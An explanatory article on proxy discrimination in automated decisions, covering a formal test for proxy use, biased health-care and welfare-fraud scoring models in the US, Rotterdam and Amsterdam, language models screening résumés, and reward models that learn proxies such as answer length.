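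In this test, a proxy stands in for an attribute that the program should not use. Suppose a lender's model infers race from postcodes and then uses race to predict repayment. Race is then a learned proxy for repayment, the real aim, and the postcode check is a proxy for race. An auditor of the city's pipe model could apply the same test with "stands under an old tree" as the suspect attribute.

### Association and influence

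The test splits a program into two parts. The first, p₁, computes an intermediate result U from the inputs. The second, p₂, takes U together with the original inputs and computes the output. The association between U and the attribute Z is

d(U, Z) = 1 − [H(U|Z) + H(Z|U)] / H(U, Z)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(U|Z) is the uncertainty about U that remains after learning Z, and H(U, Z) is the uncertainty about U and Z together. d is 1 if U and Z determine each other and 0 if they are independent.

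To measure influence, the auditor draws two people at random, with inputs x and x′. The program runs normally on the first person, and then again with the second person's intermediate result in place of the first's and everything else unchanged. Influence is the probability that the output changes:

ι = Pr[p₂(x, p₁(x)) ≠ p₂(x, p₁(x′))]

A program has *(ε, δ)-proxy use* of Z if some split has an association of at least ε and an influence above δ. The strictest version sets ε to 1 and δ to 0, so the step must match the attribute perfectly, but any influence is enough. Real proxies are imperfect and some barely affect the output, so in practice the auditor chooses other thresholds.

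### The bank's four lending rules

Datta and colleagues illustrate the definition with a bank that decides on home loans. Suppose applicants come in equal numbers from four postcodes. Everyone in w₁ and w₂ is white, and everyone in b₁ and b₂ is black. The bank also records whether each applicant has high or low interest in a loan, and half of each racial group has high interest.

| Case | Who gets a loan | Step tested | Association with race | Influence | Loan rate, white / black |
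|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | White applicants | Race | 1 | 0.5 | 100% / 0% |
| Inferred use | Applicants from w₁ and w₂ | Is the postcode w₁ or w₂? | 1 | 0.5 | 100% / 0% |
| No use | Applicants from w₁ and b₁ | Is the postcode w₁ or b₁? | 0 | 0.5 | 50% / 50% |
| Masked use | High-interest applicants from w₁ and w₂, low-interest ones from b₁ and b₂ | Is the postcode w₁ or w₂? | 1 | 0.5 | 50% / 50% |

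With explicit use, an auditor can change an applicant's recorded race and watch the decision change. With inferred use, the program never receives race, but the loan rates reveal it. The bank in the third row could have worked out race from the postcodes but didn't, because each side of its question has one white and one black postcode, so the answer carries no information about race.

The masked rule produces the same loan rates as the harmless one, but its postcode question separates the races perfectly, and changing the answer always reverses the decision. The influence is 0.5 rather than 1 because the second person drawn at random gives the same answer half the time. A black applicant who wants a loan is refused, but would have got one with a white applicant's postcode. The black applicants who get offers are those least likely to accept them, so the bank can look fair while lending mostly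 to white people.

An auditor who could not read the program might still catch this bank by comparing only applicants with the same level of interest. But in a model with dozens of inputs, the auditor would have to guess which ones to hold fixed, whereas reading the program leads directly to the postcode question.

### Why the association must run both ways

In the harmless rule, the full postcode predicts race perfectly. If prediction in that direction were enough, the rule would count as proxy use, even though the only condition it checks is unrelated to race. Datta and colleagues point out that almost any attribute can be predicted from a large enough set of inputs, so a one-way test would classify most learned models as using proxies.

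Requiring race to also predict the intermediate result removes this problem, because race does not determine which of two postcodes a person lives in. It also narrows the finding to the part of the input that correlates with race. If only the last digit of a postcode does, the proxy is that digit, and a program that ignores it does not use a proxy for race.

With the looser thresholds, the protection is only partial. The raw postcode is itself a step in the program, and its association with race in the four-postcode town is 0.5, because there is no uncertainty about race given the postcode, one bit about the postcode given race, and two bits about the pair. An auditor who set ε at 0.4 would therefore flag the harmless bank. With 1,000 equally common postcodes, the association falls to about 0.1, so the verdict on a harmless rule can depend on how finely the town is divided into postcodes.

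Tschantz's survey of rival definitions, *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), gives a case where the two-way requirement seems too strict. In a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, a user's sex can be inferred from their locker number, but the number can't be inferred from their sex, so it is not a proxy for sex under this definition. Datta and colleagues told Tschantz it is more precise to say the number can *yield* a proxy, once a program uses it to work out which room the locker is in.

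The measure can also miss a criterion that affects only a small part of a group. Suppose a bank refuses 1% of its black applicants and nobody else, and half of all applicants are black. Everyone it refuses is black, but the association between refusal and race is only about 0.005, because an applicant's being black barely helps predict whether the bank will refuse them. An auditor looking for strong proxies would miss this criterion.

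### Why the test has to read the program

It would be more convenient to define proxy use by a program's inputs and outputs alone, so that two programs with the same behaviour always got the same verdict. Datta and colleagues prove that no such definition can satisfy four conditions that all seem reasonable:

- **Explicit use.** If the attribute is an input and changing it can change the output, the program has proxy use of it.
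- **Preprocessing.** If a program has proxy use, it still has it after a change that makes it compute one of its inputs from the others instead of receiving it.
- **Dummy.** Adding or removing an input that never affects the output makes no difference.
- **Independence.** If the inputs are independent of the attribute, there is no proxy use.

A companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), gives the proof, which needs only three variables that are each 0 or 1. In the bank's terms, let Z be race, X be interest, and Y be a code that is 1 when X and Z differ and 0 when they are equal. Each variable is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and any two of them are independent.

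A bank receives Y and Z and lends when they differ. Race is an influential input, so by the first condition the bank has proxy use of race. Now add X as an input that the bank ignores, which changes nothing. Next, let the bank compute Y from X and Z instead of receiving it. By the preprocessing condition it still has proxy use. But the program now compares X with Z and then compares the result with Z again, and the two comparisons cancel:

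(X ⊕ Z) ⊕ Z = X

The symbol ⊕ means "1 if the two differ". The bank's output is the applicant's interest, and race never affects it, so race is a dummy input and can be removed. The remaining program's only input, X, is independent of race, so by the last condition it has no proxy use. The conditions therefore imply both that the same program has proxy use and that it does not.

Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by applying the conditions to the program's text. A program written as (X ⊕ Z) ⊕ Z then counts as proxy use of race and one written as X does not, even though both treat every applicant identically. Someone could therefore try to hide a proxy by rewriting the program. The researchers accept this and assume that whoever runs the system is not trying to evade the test.

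Giving up the preprocessing condition and treating a proxy as harmless when its effect cancels out would also clear the masked bank, where a white postcode and a black one each lead to a loan half the time. Tschantz reports that a rival definition by Kilbertus and colleagues treats cancelling this way. That definition would clear the bank because it compares the overall probability of each output under different values of the proxy and lets the other inputs vary.

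The two cases seem different because of who bears the effect. In the program from the proof, race cancels out within every decision, so no applicant has grounds to complain. At the masked bank it cancels out only across applicants, and those with a high interest and a black postcode lose their loans. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) makes the same point about predictive policing. If the police "repaired" a biased model by lowering the risk scores of arbitrarily chosen members of a disadvantaged group until the averages matched, the model would still be unfair to the other members. The text-based definition detects both kinds of case, but it also flags programs that harm nobody.

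### Searching a program and repairing it

The search algorithm treats each expression in the program in turn as the intermediate computation and measures its association and influence. If an expression occurs in several places, the algorithm also tries every combination of those places. It returns each split that passes both thresholds as a *witness*, which shows where in the program the proxy is. If the measurements are accurate, the algorithm finds every proxy use that the definition covers for the splits it considers. Many measurements on one sample will produce some strong associations by chance, so the researchers also describe checking the witnesses on data the search did not use.

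To repair a program, a second algorithm replaces an expression in or near the proxy with a constant. It chooses the replacement that reduces accuracy the least while bringing the association or the influence below its threshold. For the masked bank, it could replace the answer to the postcode question with a constant "yes". The bank would then lend to everyone with a high interest, which would change all of its decisions about black applicants, or half of its decisions overall.

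To test both algorithms, the researchers trained one tree to predict the grades of Portuguese school students and another to predict alcohol use, then planted the second in the first at random positions as a proxy. The search found the planted tree every time, as the theory guarantees. The share of predictions left unchanged by the repair fell linearly as the planted proxy's influence rose, so removing a weak proxy changed few predictions.

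### Results on real data

In one test, the researchers removed gender from about 48,000 US census records and trained a decision tree to predict who earned more than $50,000, as a bank might when deciding on loans. The tree first checked relationship status, which still revealed gender in most cases because two of its values were "husband" and "wife". The algorithm replaced a later check on education with a constant, which left the relationship check in place but greatly reduced its influence.

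The companion paper shows why deleting the revealing input, the more obvious remedy, may not be enough. Datta and colleagues used the same census data to look for proxies for marital status and again found relationship status. They deleted it and trained a new tree. The new tree's output had little association with marital status, but training had built a new proxy inside it (at thresholds of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1) by combining age, sex and capital losses. An auditor might have approved each of these inputs individually.

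The search also found a masked pattern in data from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US court case about promotion exams for 118 firefighters in New Haven. The association between race and the output of the whole decision procedure was 0.044, compared with 0.051 for the lieutenant decision alone and 0.060 for the captain decision alone. Passing the lieutenant exam perfectly predicted that a firefighter was not from a minority, but failing it was a much weaker predictor of minority status, which kept the two-way association low. Datta and colleagues think the gap between the associations for the separate decisions and for the whole procedure explains why exam scores differed by race while pass rates appeared not to. With so few firefighters, some of this small gap could be due to chance.

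### Deciding whether a proxy use is acceptable

None of these measurements shows that a program does anything wrong. Datta and colleagues leave that decision to a *normative judgment oracle*, which in practice means people, such as a compliance team with legal, ethical and technical experts. The oracle reviews a witness and decides whether that proxy use is appropriate. Only the uses it rejects count as proxy discrimination, and the repair algorithm does not change the others.

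Two findings in the companion paper show why a number can't replace this judgment. The tree that predicted poor grades used a question about study time that was also a proxy for alcohol use. The researchers considered this acceptable because study time clearly matters for grades. They would have been concerned if the proxy had been the father's education, because the school would have been inferring a student's behaviour from family background. In another test, a tree trained on Indonesian survey data to target contraceptive advertising used education as a proxy for religion. The researchers thought this use might be improper.

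Tschantz argues that the definition sometimes brings in an attribute that plays no real part in the decision. The gene variant that causes sickle cell anaemia is more common in some racial groups than in others, so a program that predicts the disease from a test for the variant might count as using a proxy for race. He finds this odd, because the variant is much more closely related to the disease than to race. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) describes a narrower legal definition by Prince and Schwarcz that would avoid this problem. It requires the proxy to predict the outcome because of a causal link between the protected characteristic and the outcome. The gene test would presumably not qualify, because it predicts the disease directly. But applying this definition requires knowledge of causes that an auditor with a program and a data set often lacks, and that Datta and colleagues'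 measurements don't require.

### An extension to linear models

The search becomes impractical for models that add up many weighted inputs, because any selection of terms could be an intermediate computation. With 90 inputs there are about 10²⁷ selections. Yeom and colleagues solved this for linear regression, where the prediction is Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ. They let a component of the model include any fraction αᵢ, from 0 to 1, of each term:

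P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ

association: Cov(P, Z)² / (Var(P) · Var(Z))

influence: Var(P) / Var(Ŷ)

Association is the square of the correlation coefficient, and influence compares how much the component varies to how much the prediction varies. These choices turn the search into a geometrical problem that a computer solved in under a second for the paper's data. The fast version of the search can flag components that aren't proxies, but if it finds no proxy, the model has none above the thresholds.

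They trained such a model to predict violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 90 inputs, after removing every direct measure of race. The protected attribute was the difference between the percentages of black and white residents. The strongest association between any single input and this attribute was 0.73, but a combination of 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) notes that institutions often keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables". A list that rates each variable separately would miss a proxy formed by combining inputs.

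Another component had an influence of 14.5, meaning that its variance was 14.5 times that of the prediction, because other terms cancelled most of its effect. In a simpler case, where inputs A and B are equal for everybody, the model 10A − 9B always gives the same prediction as the model A, but the term 10A has an influence of 100. As in the proof with three variables, the result depends on how the model is written.

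Yeom and colleagues also built part of the normative judgment into the search by letting an auditor declare one input *exempt*, for example because it plausibly causes the outcome. The search then ignores a proxy if the proxy falls below the thresholds without that input and is not much more closely associated with the attribute than the input alone is. In a linear imitation of a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of involvement in a shooting, the search found no component whose association with race was 0.033 or more once gang membership was exempt.

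### Where the test stops working

The auditor has to name the attribute in advance and have data on it. They can use the search to confirm that a model uses race or old trees, but not to discover a criterion that nobody suspects. Many organisations do not record the attributes they are forbidden to use, so the auditor may first have to infer them from other data. Datta and colleagues defend this by arguing that the purpose is different, but errors in the inferred attribute will carry over into the measured associations.

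The result also holds only for the population in the data. Tschantz imagines an input whose correlation with a protected attribute is absent worldwide, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. A hiring program sold worldwide might use this input mostly in Atlanta, and the population the auditor samples determines whether the input counts as a proxy. With enough populations and measures to choose from, an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and label almost any input a proxy.

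The program must also be open to inspection and have a manageable list of steps, which a neural network lacks. Datta and colleagues' language can express a network as a program, but the program would be prohibitively large. A criterion may also be spread over many neurons that each have little influence. Datta and colleagues' search would miss such a proxy because it considers only single expressions and limited combinations of them. Researchers can still apply the two conditions to parts of a network they have reason to suspect. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), for example, measures how strongly groups of neurons respond to text about different races, then suppresses those groups to see whether the output changes.

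## Components that select people

A scoring component turns a person's file into a number, and people who score above a threshold get a nurse, an interview or a visit from an investigator. To build one, an organisation labels past cases, for example as "fraud" or "no fraud", and trains a model to predict the label from the rest of the file. The designers choose the label, the inputs and the threshold, and usually write them down. Training determines how the model weighs the inputs, so the model can learn to rely on a proxy that nobody specified.

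### Health costs as a written criterion

Bias can also come from the label, without any learned proxy. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to find patients who need extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The study used records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the extra-care programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked their doctor to consider enrolling them if it was above the 55th.

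At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. To estimate the effect, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

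The manufacturer trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs, without race as an input, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, for example, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients had costs $1,801 lower per year, because they received less care. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, work and distrust of doctors.

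Cost is a specified proxy because the manufacturer chose it as the training objective. The rest of the industry used it too. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted costs. More accurate training would not have solved the problem, since even a perfect predictor of costs ranks a patient who gets little care below an equally sick one who gets more. A critic who knew the objective could have foreseen this without seeing any scores.

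Changing the label considerably reduced the bias. The researchers trained new models in the same way, and Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. According to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*, the original algorithm failed to account for nearly 50,000 chronic conditions in Black patients, and a retrained algorithm reduced that number to fewer than 8,000. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for choosing a less biased label using a small sample, in this case 1,024 patients.

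Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. If doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score, the figure would have been 26.9%.

### Rotterdam's fraud model

Rotterdam began using a learned model in 2017 to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consultancy Accenture helped build it. PS News (2023) reports that the model was trained on 12,707 past investigations, each labelled by whether the investigators had found fraud. The model took 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It produced a risk score between 0 and 1 by combining 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions and each correcting the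 errors of the trees before it.

The city ranked recipients by score and typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people from the top of the list each year. Some only had to show documents, while investigators visited others at home, reportedly going through their laundry and counting toothbrushes. The city cut or ended some people's benefits, or demanded large repayments, because of small errors.

The city had chosen to include about 20 inputs related to language, but nobody had written a rule that poor Dutch should count as a sign of fraud. To find out how the model used these inputs, journalists at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years obtaining the model and its code. They also got the training data, which the city had disclosed by accident. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe making two copies of the data, one in which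 everyone had poor Dutch and one in which everyone had good Dutch, with everything else unchanged. They ran both copies through the model and counted how many people scored above the cutoff for the riskiest 10% in the original data. People were about 2.2 times as likely to score above it in the copy with poor Dutch as in the copy with good Dutch.

Because the copies differed only in language, the difference in scores must have come from the language inputs. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of the actual groups, which can overstate or understate an input's effect. For example, parents were over-represented among the high scores by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other things that parents tended to have in common. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than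 men's, but changing only the recorded sex produced a difference of almost 0.02, so other characteristics had hidden about half of the effect.

Some of the model's criteria would have looked odd in a written rule. Caseworkers were less likely to leave comments in fields such as "attitude" for people with poor language skills, and in one of the profiles that the journalists tested, the missing comments slightly raised the score. Many recipients had the language code "0", and the city admitted that it did not know what the code meant. People with this code were over-represented among the high scores, but the journalists report only a correlation, so the code itself may have had no influence.

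Age affected the score more than any other input, and younger people scored higher. The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880. The model had thus learned its most influential criterion from very few examples of the people it treated as most suspicious.

The test shows what changed the scores, but not whether they became less accurate. It also creates some unlikely combinations of traits, such as a person over 60 with a small child. Braun and colleagues repeated the tests on artificial data that resembled the real files and got mostly similar results.

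### How a threshold magnifies a small difference

When Braun and colleagues changed only the recorded sex, scores differed by just 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. A small difference in scores can have this effect because the threshold excludes most scores and selects only those at one end.

Suppose that the scores of two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.15, and that one group averages 0.50 and the other 0.52. The share of each group above the threshold then depends on where the threshold is:

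| Threshold | Group averaging 0.50 | Group averaging 0.52 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50.0% | 55.3% | 1.11 |
| 0.70 | 9.1% | 11.5% | 1.26 |
| 0.90 | 0.38% | 0.56% | 1.47 |

The middle row is close to the figures for Rotterdam, where about 9.0% of the files were above the threshold when everyone was a man and 11.3% when everyone was a woman. The ratio grows with the threshold because high scores become rare very quickly, so a small shift in scores adds many people relative to the few already above the threshold. An organisation that can investigate only a few people will therefore select the two groups more unequally than one that investigates half of everyone, even if both use the same model.

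Small effects can also add up. In Rotterdam, the journalists changed every record in the data to describe a migrant mother with a certain combination of characteristics. More than 26% of the changed records were above the threshold for being flagged, over five times the share for people with the opposite characteristics.

### Amsterdam's attempt to remove the bias

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, called Smart Check, to decide which new welfare applications needed investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and gave it only 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, age, nationality and postcodes, and chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace back to the inputs. Applications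 that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
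|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model had no information about nationality, so some combination of the permitted inputs must have produced the difference. The figures show only that nationality correlated with being flagged, not which combination was responsible. The Rotterdam tests, by contrast, showed that particular inputs changed the score. An auditor could use Datta and colleagues' test for proxy use to look for the combination.

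The city decided to equalise the second measure in the table, the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, by *reweighting*, which makes some training examples count for more than others. It gave more weight to applications that had deserved investigation if the applicant had a Western nationality, and less if the applicant had a non-Western one. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. Before the change, non-Western applicants were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged, and afterwards the two groups were nearly equal. The City of Amsterdam claimed in the Dutch government's register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic, and that it was better than city staff at finding applications worth investigating.

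The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. The city ended the pilot in November 2023.

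Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold set too low. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the actual population. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting had balanced the errors on one set of past applications, but this did not guarantee that they would stay balanced on new ones. Chance may also have contributed, since only some of the 1,600 applicants were wrongly flagged.

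Correcting one difference had already made another worse. Full-time parents were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting widened that gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unequal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain postcodes.

After ending the pilot, Amsterdam returned to a process that had its own biases. The city's own analysis found that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Pulitzer Center quotes Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, who described the decision to return as "a bit like no decision".

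### Feedback from selective inspection

Both cities trained their models on past investigations, which could find fraud only among the people investigated. If a city then uses its model to choose whom to investigate and trains the next version on the results, an early imbalance in who gets investigated can sustain itself.

In an invented example, 10,000 people in the north of a city and 10,000 in the south receive benefits, and 10% of each group break the rules. In the first year, the city inspects 1,500 recipients in the north and 500 in the south, chosen at random within each area. It finds 150 cases in the north and 50 in the south.

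Suppose the records treat everyone who was not inspected as honest. The recorded rate is then 1.5% in the north and 0.5% in the south, so a model trained on the records assigns northerners three times the risk it assigns southerners. If the city divides its next 2,000 inspections in proportion to these rates, it will again inspect 1,500 people in the north and 500 in the south, and find 150 and 50 cases. This can repeat for years without any sign in the records that the true rates are equal.

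A threshold makes the problem worse. If the city inspects the 2,000 people with the highest scores, and area is the model's only input, every inspection is in the north. The city finds 200 cases there and none in the south, which looks like proof that the model was right.

In Rotterdam, the training data contained only people whom the city had investigated. This removes the problem in the example, because 150 out of 1,500 and 50 out of 500 are both 10%. But the problem returns if the city chooses people differently in the two areas. Say it inspects 1,000 northerners because of tips from neighbours and finds 300 cases, and inspects 1,000 southerners at random and finds 100. The model learns a rate of 30% for the north and 10% for the south. The city therefore carries out its next 2,000 inspections in the north, this time without tips, and finds 200 cases. The rate for the north over both years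 falls to 500 out of 3,000, or 17%. After 2,000 more inspections of northerners, the new data have corrected part of the error, but northerners still look riskier.

Rotterdam's training data mixed cases in this way. Some investigations began with anonymous tips, some covered everyone in a category, such as young men on welfare in one neighbourhood, and some picked people at random. The city also retrained the model every year. Braun and colleagues therefore had good reason to suspect feedback, but they did not measure its effect on the scores.

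Random inspections can reveal the problem because they do not depend on the model or on anyone's suspicions. In Rotterdam, random inspections found some kind of violation in about 21% of cases, compared with around half in the training data. A city that keeps the random cases separate can use them to check each group's recorded rate, but Rotterdam combined them with the other cases in its training data.

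Even if the city inspected everybody, feedback from the inspections could not correct the labels. If caseworkers more often mistake an honest error for fraud when the applicant belongs to a certain ethnic group, every inspection is another chance to make that mistake. Sennay Ghebreab, scientific director of the Civic AI Lab in Amsterdam, raised this concern about Smart Check.

### Language models that screen applicants

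An employer can use a language model to screen applicants without training it on any hiring decisions. The model's criteria then come from its general training and the employer's instructions, not from hiring labels that could be wrong. An instruction to choose the best-qualified candidates does not specify what the model should treat as evidence of qualification.

A component that selects people may treat an applicant's dialect as evidence. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) links dialect prejudice to the decisions language models make about people. An employer who never mentions dialect could still select by it, because it is present in whatever an applicant writes. Giving the model the same content in two dialects would test for this. If the decision changes, the applicant's experience cannot be the reason, because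 it is the same in both versions.

A model may also prefer its own text. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this with 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was widely used. They had seven language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, write other versions of each résumé, and then used the models as evaluators. The measured bias in favour of a model's own version over the human one, controlling for content quality, ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models.

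Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Each simulation produced a shortlist, which is another kind of threshold because a candidate who just misses it gets nothing. Candidates who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. The advantage was greatest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smaller in agriculture and the arts.

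The experiment provides good evidence that the way a résumé was written affected the evaluation, because each candidate's background stayed the same. It is less clear which property of the writing mattered. The paper attributes the preference to *self-recognition*, a model's ability to identify its own output, and cites earlier work in which models that were better at this also preferred their own text more strongly. But the results were mixed when the models compared their own résumés with those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own, with a bias of 69% against LLaMA 3.3-70B and 28% against GPT-4o, while GPT-4o and LLaMA showed no consistent preference. Those two may have favoured the style that language models share rather than their own.

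To reduce the bias against human-written résumés, the researchers told the evaluators to ignore where a résumé came from. In another test, they combined the evaluator's vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own text. These measures cut the bias by between 17% and 63%. The reductions fit the self-recognition explanation, but telling evaluators to concentrate on substance could also reduce a general preference for polished prose. The models are all now several generations old, and no employer made any of the decisions, so the percentages may not apply to hiring today.

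If employers do select this way, applicants will have a reason to adopt the preferred style. Xu and colleagues warn that this style could become entrenched over repeated rounds of hiring. This feedback would differ from that in welfare inspections because the applicants themselves would be changing the data. The preference would favour people with access to the right tool until every résumé came from the same model, after which it would no longer separate the candidates.

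### When a correlated feature is legitimate

Braun and colleagues accept that a fraud model is supposed to give higher scores to higher-risk groups. If young people do break the rules more often, a model that scored every age group equally would be less accurate. Kusner and Loftus report a similar criticism in a 2020 article, that equal rates are a poor test of fairness for violent crime arrests because men commit more violent crime. The article appears in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

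The law also permits some differences. Dutch authorities fighting welfare fraud have wide powers to profile recipients, including by characteristics that the law would otherwise protect. Kusner and Loftus explain that a US employment guideline, the 80% rule, requires each group's acceptance rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. If 25% of women get a job offer, at least 20% of men should.

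That rule would give mixed results for the simulated shortlists. If one group has a 23% advantage, the other is selected at about 81% of its rate, which just passes, but with a 60% advantage the figure is under 63%, which fails. However, people who write their own résumés are not a protected group, and Xu and colleagues observe that existing fairness audits do not directly address this bias. The result of a rule based on ratios also depends on which outcome it counts. In the Rotterdam test, men were flagged at about 80% of the rate for women, but women were not flagged at more than 97% of the corresponding rate for men.

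Using a feature to select people can be unlawful even if the feature is predictive. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that classifying people as high-risk based on language is indirect discrimination by origin. Rotterdam replied that some people born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy, but eventually agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

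Rotterdam's label covered many kinds of violation, including failures to report a change in income or living arrangements. Someone who reads Dutch poorly may be more likely to miss such a requirement. Poor Dutch would then predict the label but be a bad way to find people who cheat on purpose. Whether the model selected the wrong people depends on whether the city meant to find cheats or anyone with an error in their file. The city said it aimed to discover changes quickly, so that people would receive neither too much nor too little.

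People who agree on a model's aim can still draw opposite conclusions from the same figures about whether it is fair. Amsterdam's original model was wrong less often when it flagged non-Dutch applicants than when it flagged Dutch ones (33% against 40%), but among people who had done nothing to deserve investigation, it flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and only 26% of the Dutch. These figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones had been labelled worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports notes that when such rates really differ, reducing one kind of unfairness necessarily increases another, so the city had to choose which error mattered more. But if the difference came from how investigators applied the label, which the city admitted was subjective, the lower rate of wrong flags would be much weaker evidence that the model was fair to non-Dutch applicants.

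To settle a particular case, an auditor would need reliable outcomes for people chosen at random. The auditor could then check whether people with the same score break the rules equally often in each group, and how much accuracy the model loses without the disputed feature. In Rotterdam's evaluation, the model was only 50% more accurate than random selection, so the feature would have added little accuracy. The city had outcomes for some people it had investigated at random, but it refused to give the journalists the fraud labels, citing privacy.

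## Learned graders and what they reward

Developers also use learned components, called *graders*, to score the work of other AI systems. A grader's scores can determine which answers users see, which examples go into a training set, and which habits training strengthens in another model. If a grader rewards a property that nobody specified, models trained or selected with it will tend to acquire that property.

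### Reward models

A *reward model* takes a question and an answer and returns a number, the reward. To train one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, and a person or another model marks the better answer in each pair. Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If r(A), the reward for answer A, is 2 and r(B) is 1, the predicted chance that A wins is σ(1), or about 73%. Training reduces −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is small when the winner's reward is much higher than the loser's. Both the prediction and this loss depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a question would change neither.

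*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that the labels show which answer won but not why. Suppose the longer answer won 60% of the comparisons because longer answers often contained more useful facts. A reward model that could detect only length would fit these labels best by giving the longer answer an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The model would have learned length as a proxy for usefulness, so it would give the same advantage to an answer that is long because it repeats itself.

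Developers can use the rewards in *best-of-n selection*, where a model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. They can also train the model on the rewards, as in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

### Language models as judges

Instead of training a reward model, a developer can ask a general language model to grade answers, a method called *LLM-as-a-judge*. The judge may compare two answers, rate one answer on a scale, or check it against a list of criteria called a *rubric*. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a 2023 study found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. But a judge can agree with people this often and still rely on a proxy, since its remaining errors may all favour the same kind of answer.

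### Length, format and confident wording

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models for preferences of this kind in *One Bias After Another* (2026). For length, they used school mathematics problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. Each problem had a wrong answer (about 184 words on average), a concise correct answer (about 171) and a wordy correct answer (about 477). A reward model that ignored length would pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or wordy.

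Answer length affected the judgments of all five graders. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance with concise answers but usually picked the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models were instead more likely to reject a correct answer if it was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected it.

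Formatting can act as a proxy separate from length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length by counting characters and formatting by counting paragraph breaks, since language models tend to write in several paragraphs. Comparing ordinary answers makes it hard to isolate the effect of formatting, because well-organised answers may also be better. Comparing the same words with and without paragraph breaks would separate the effect of formatting from that of quality.

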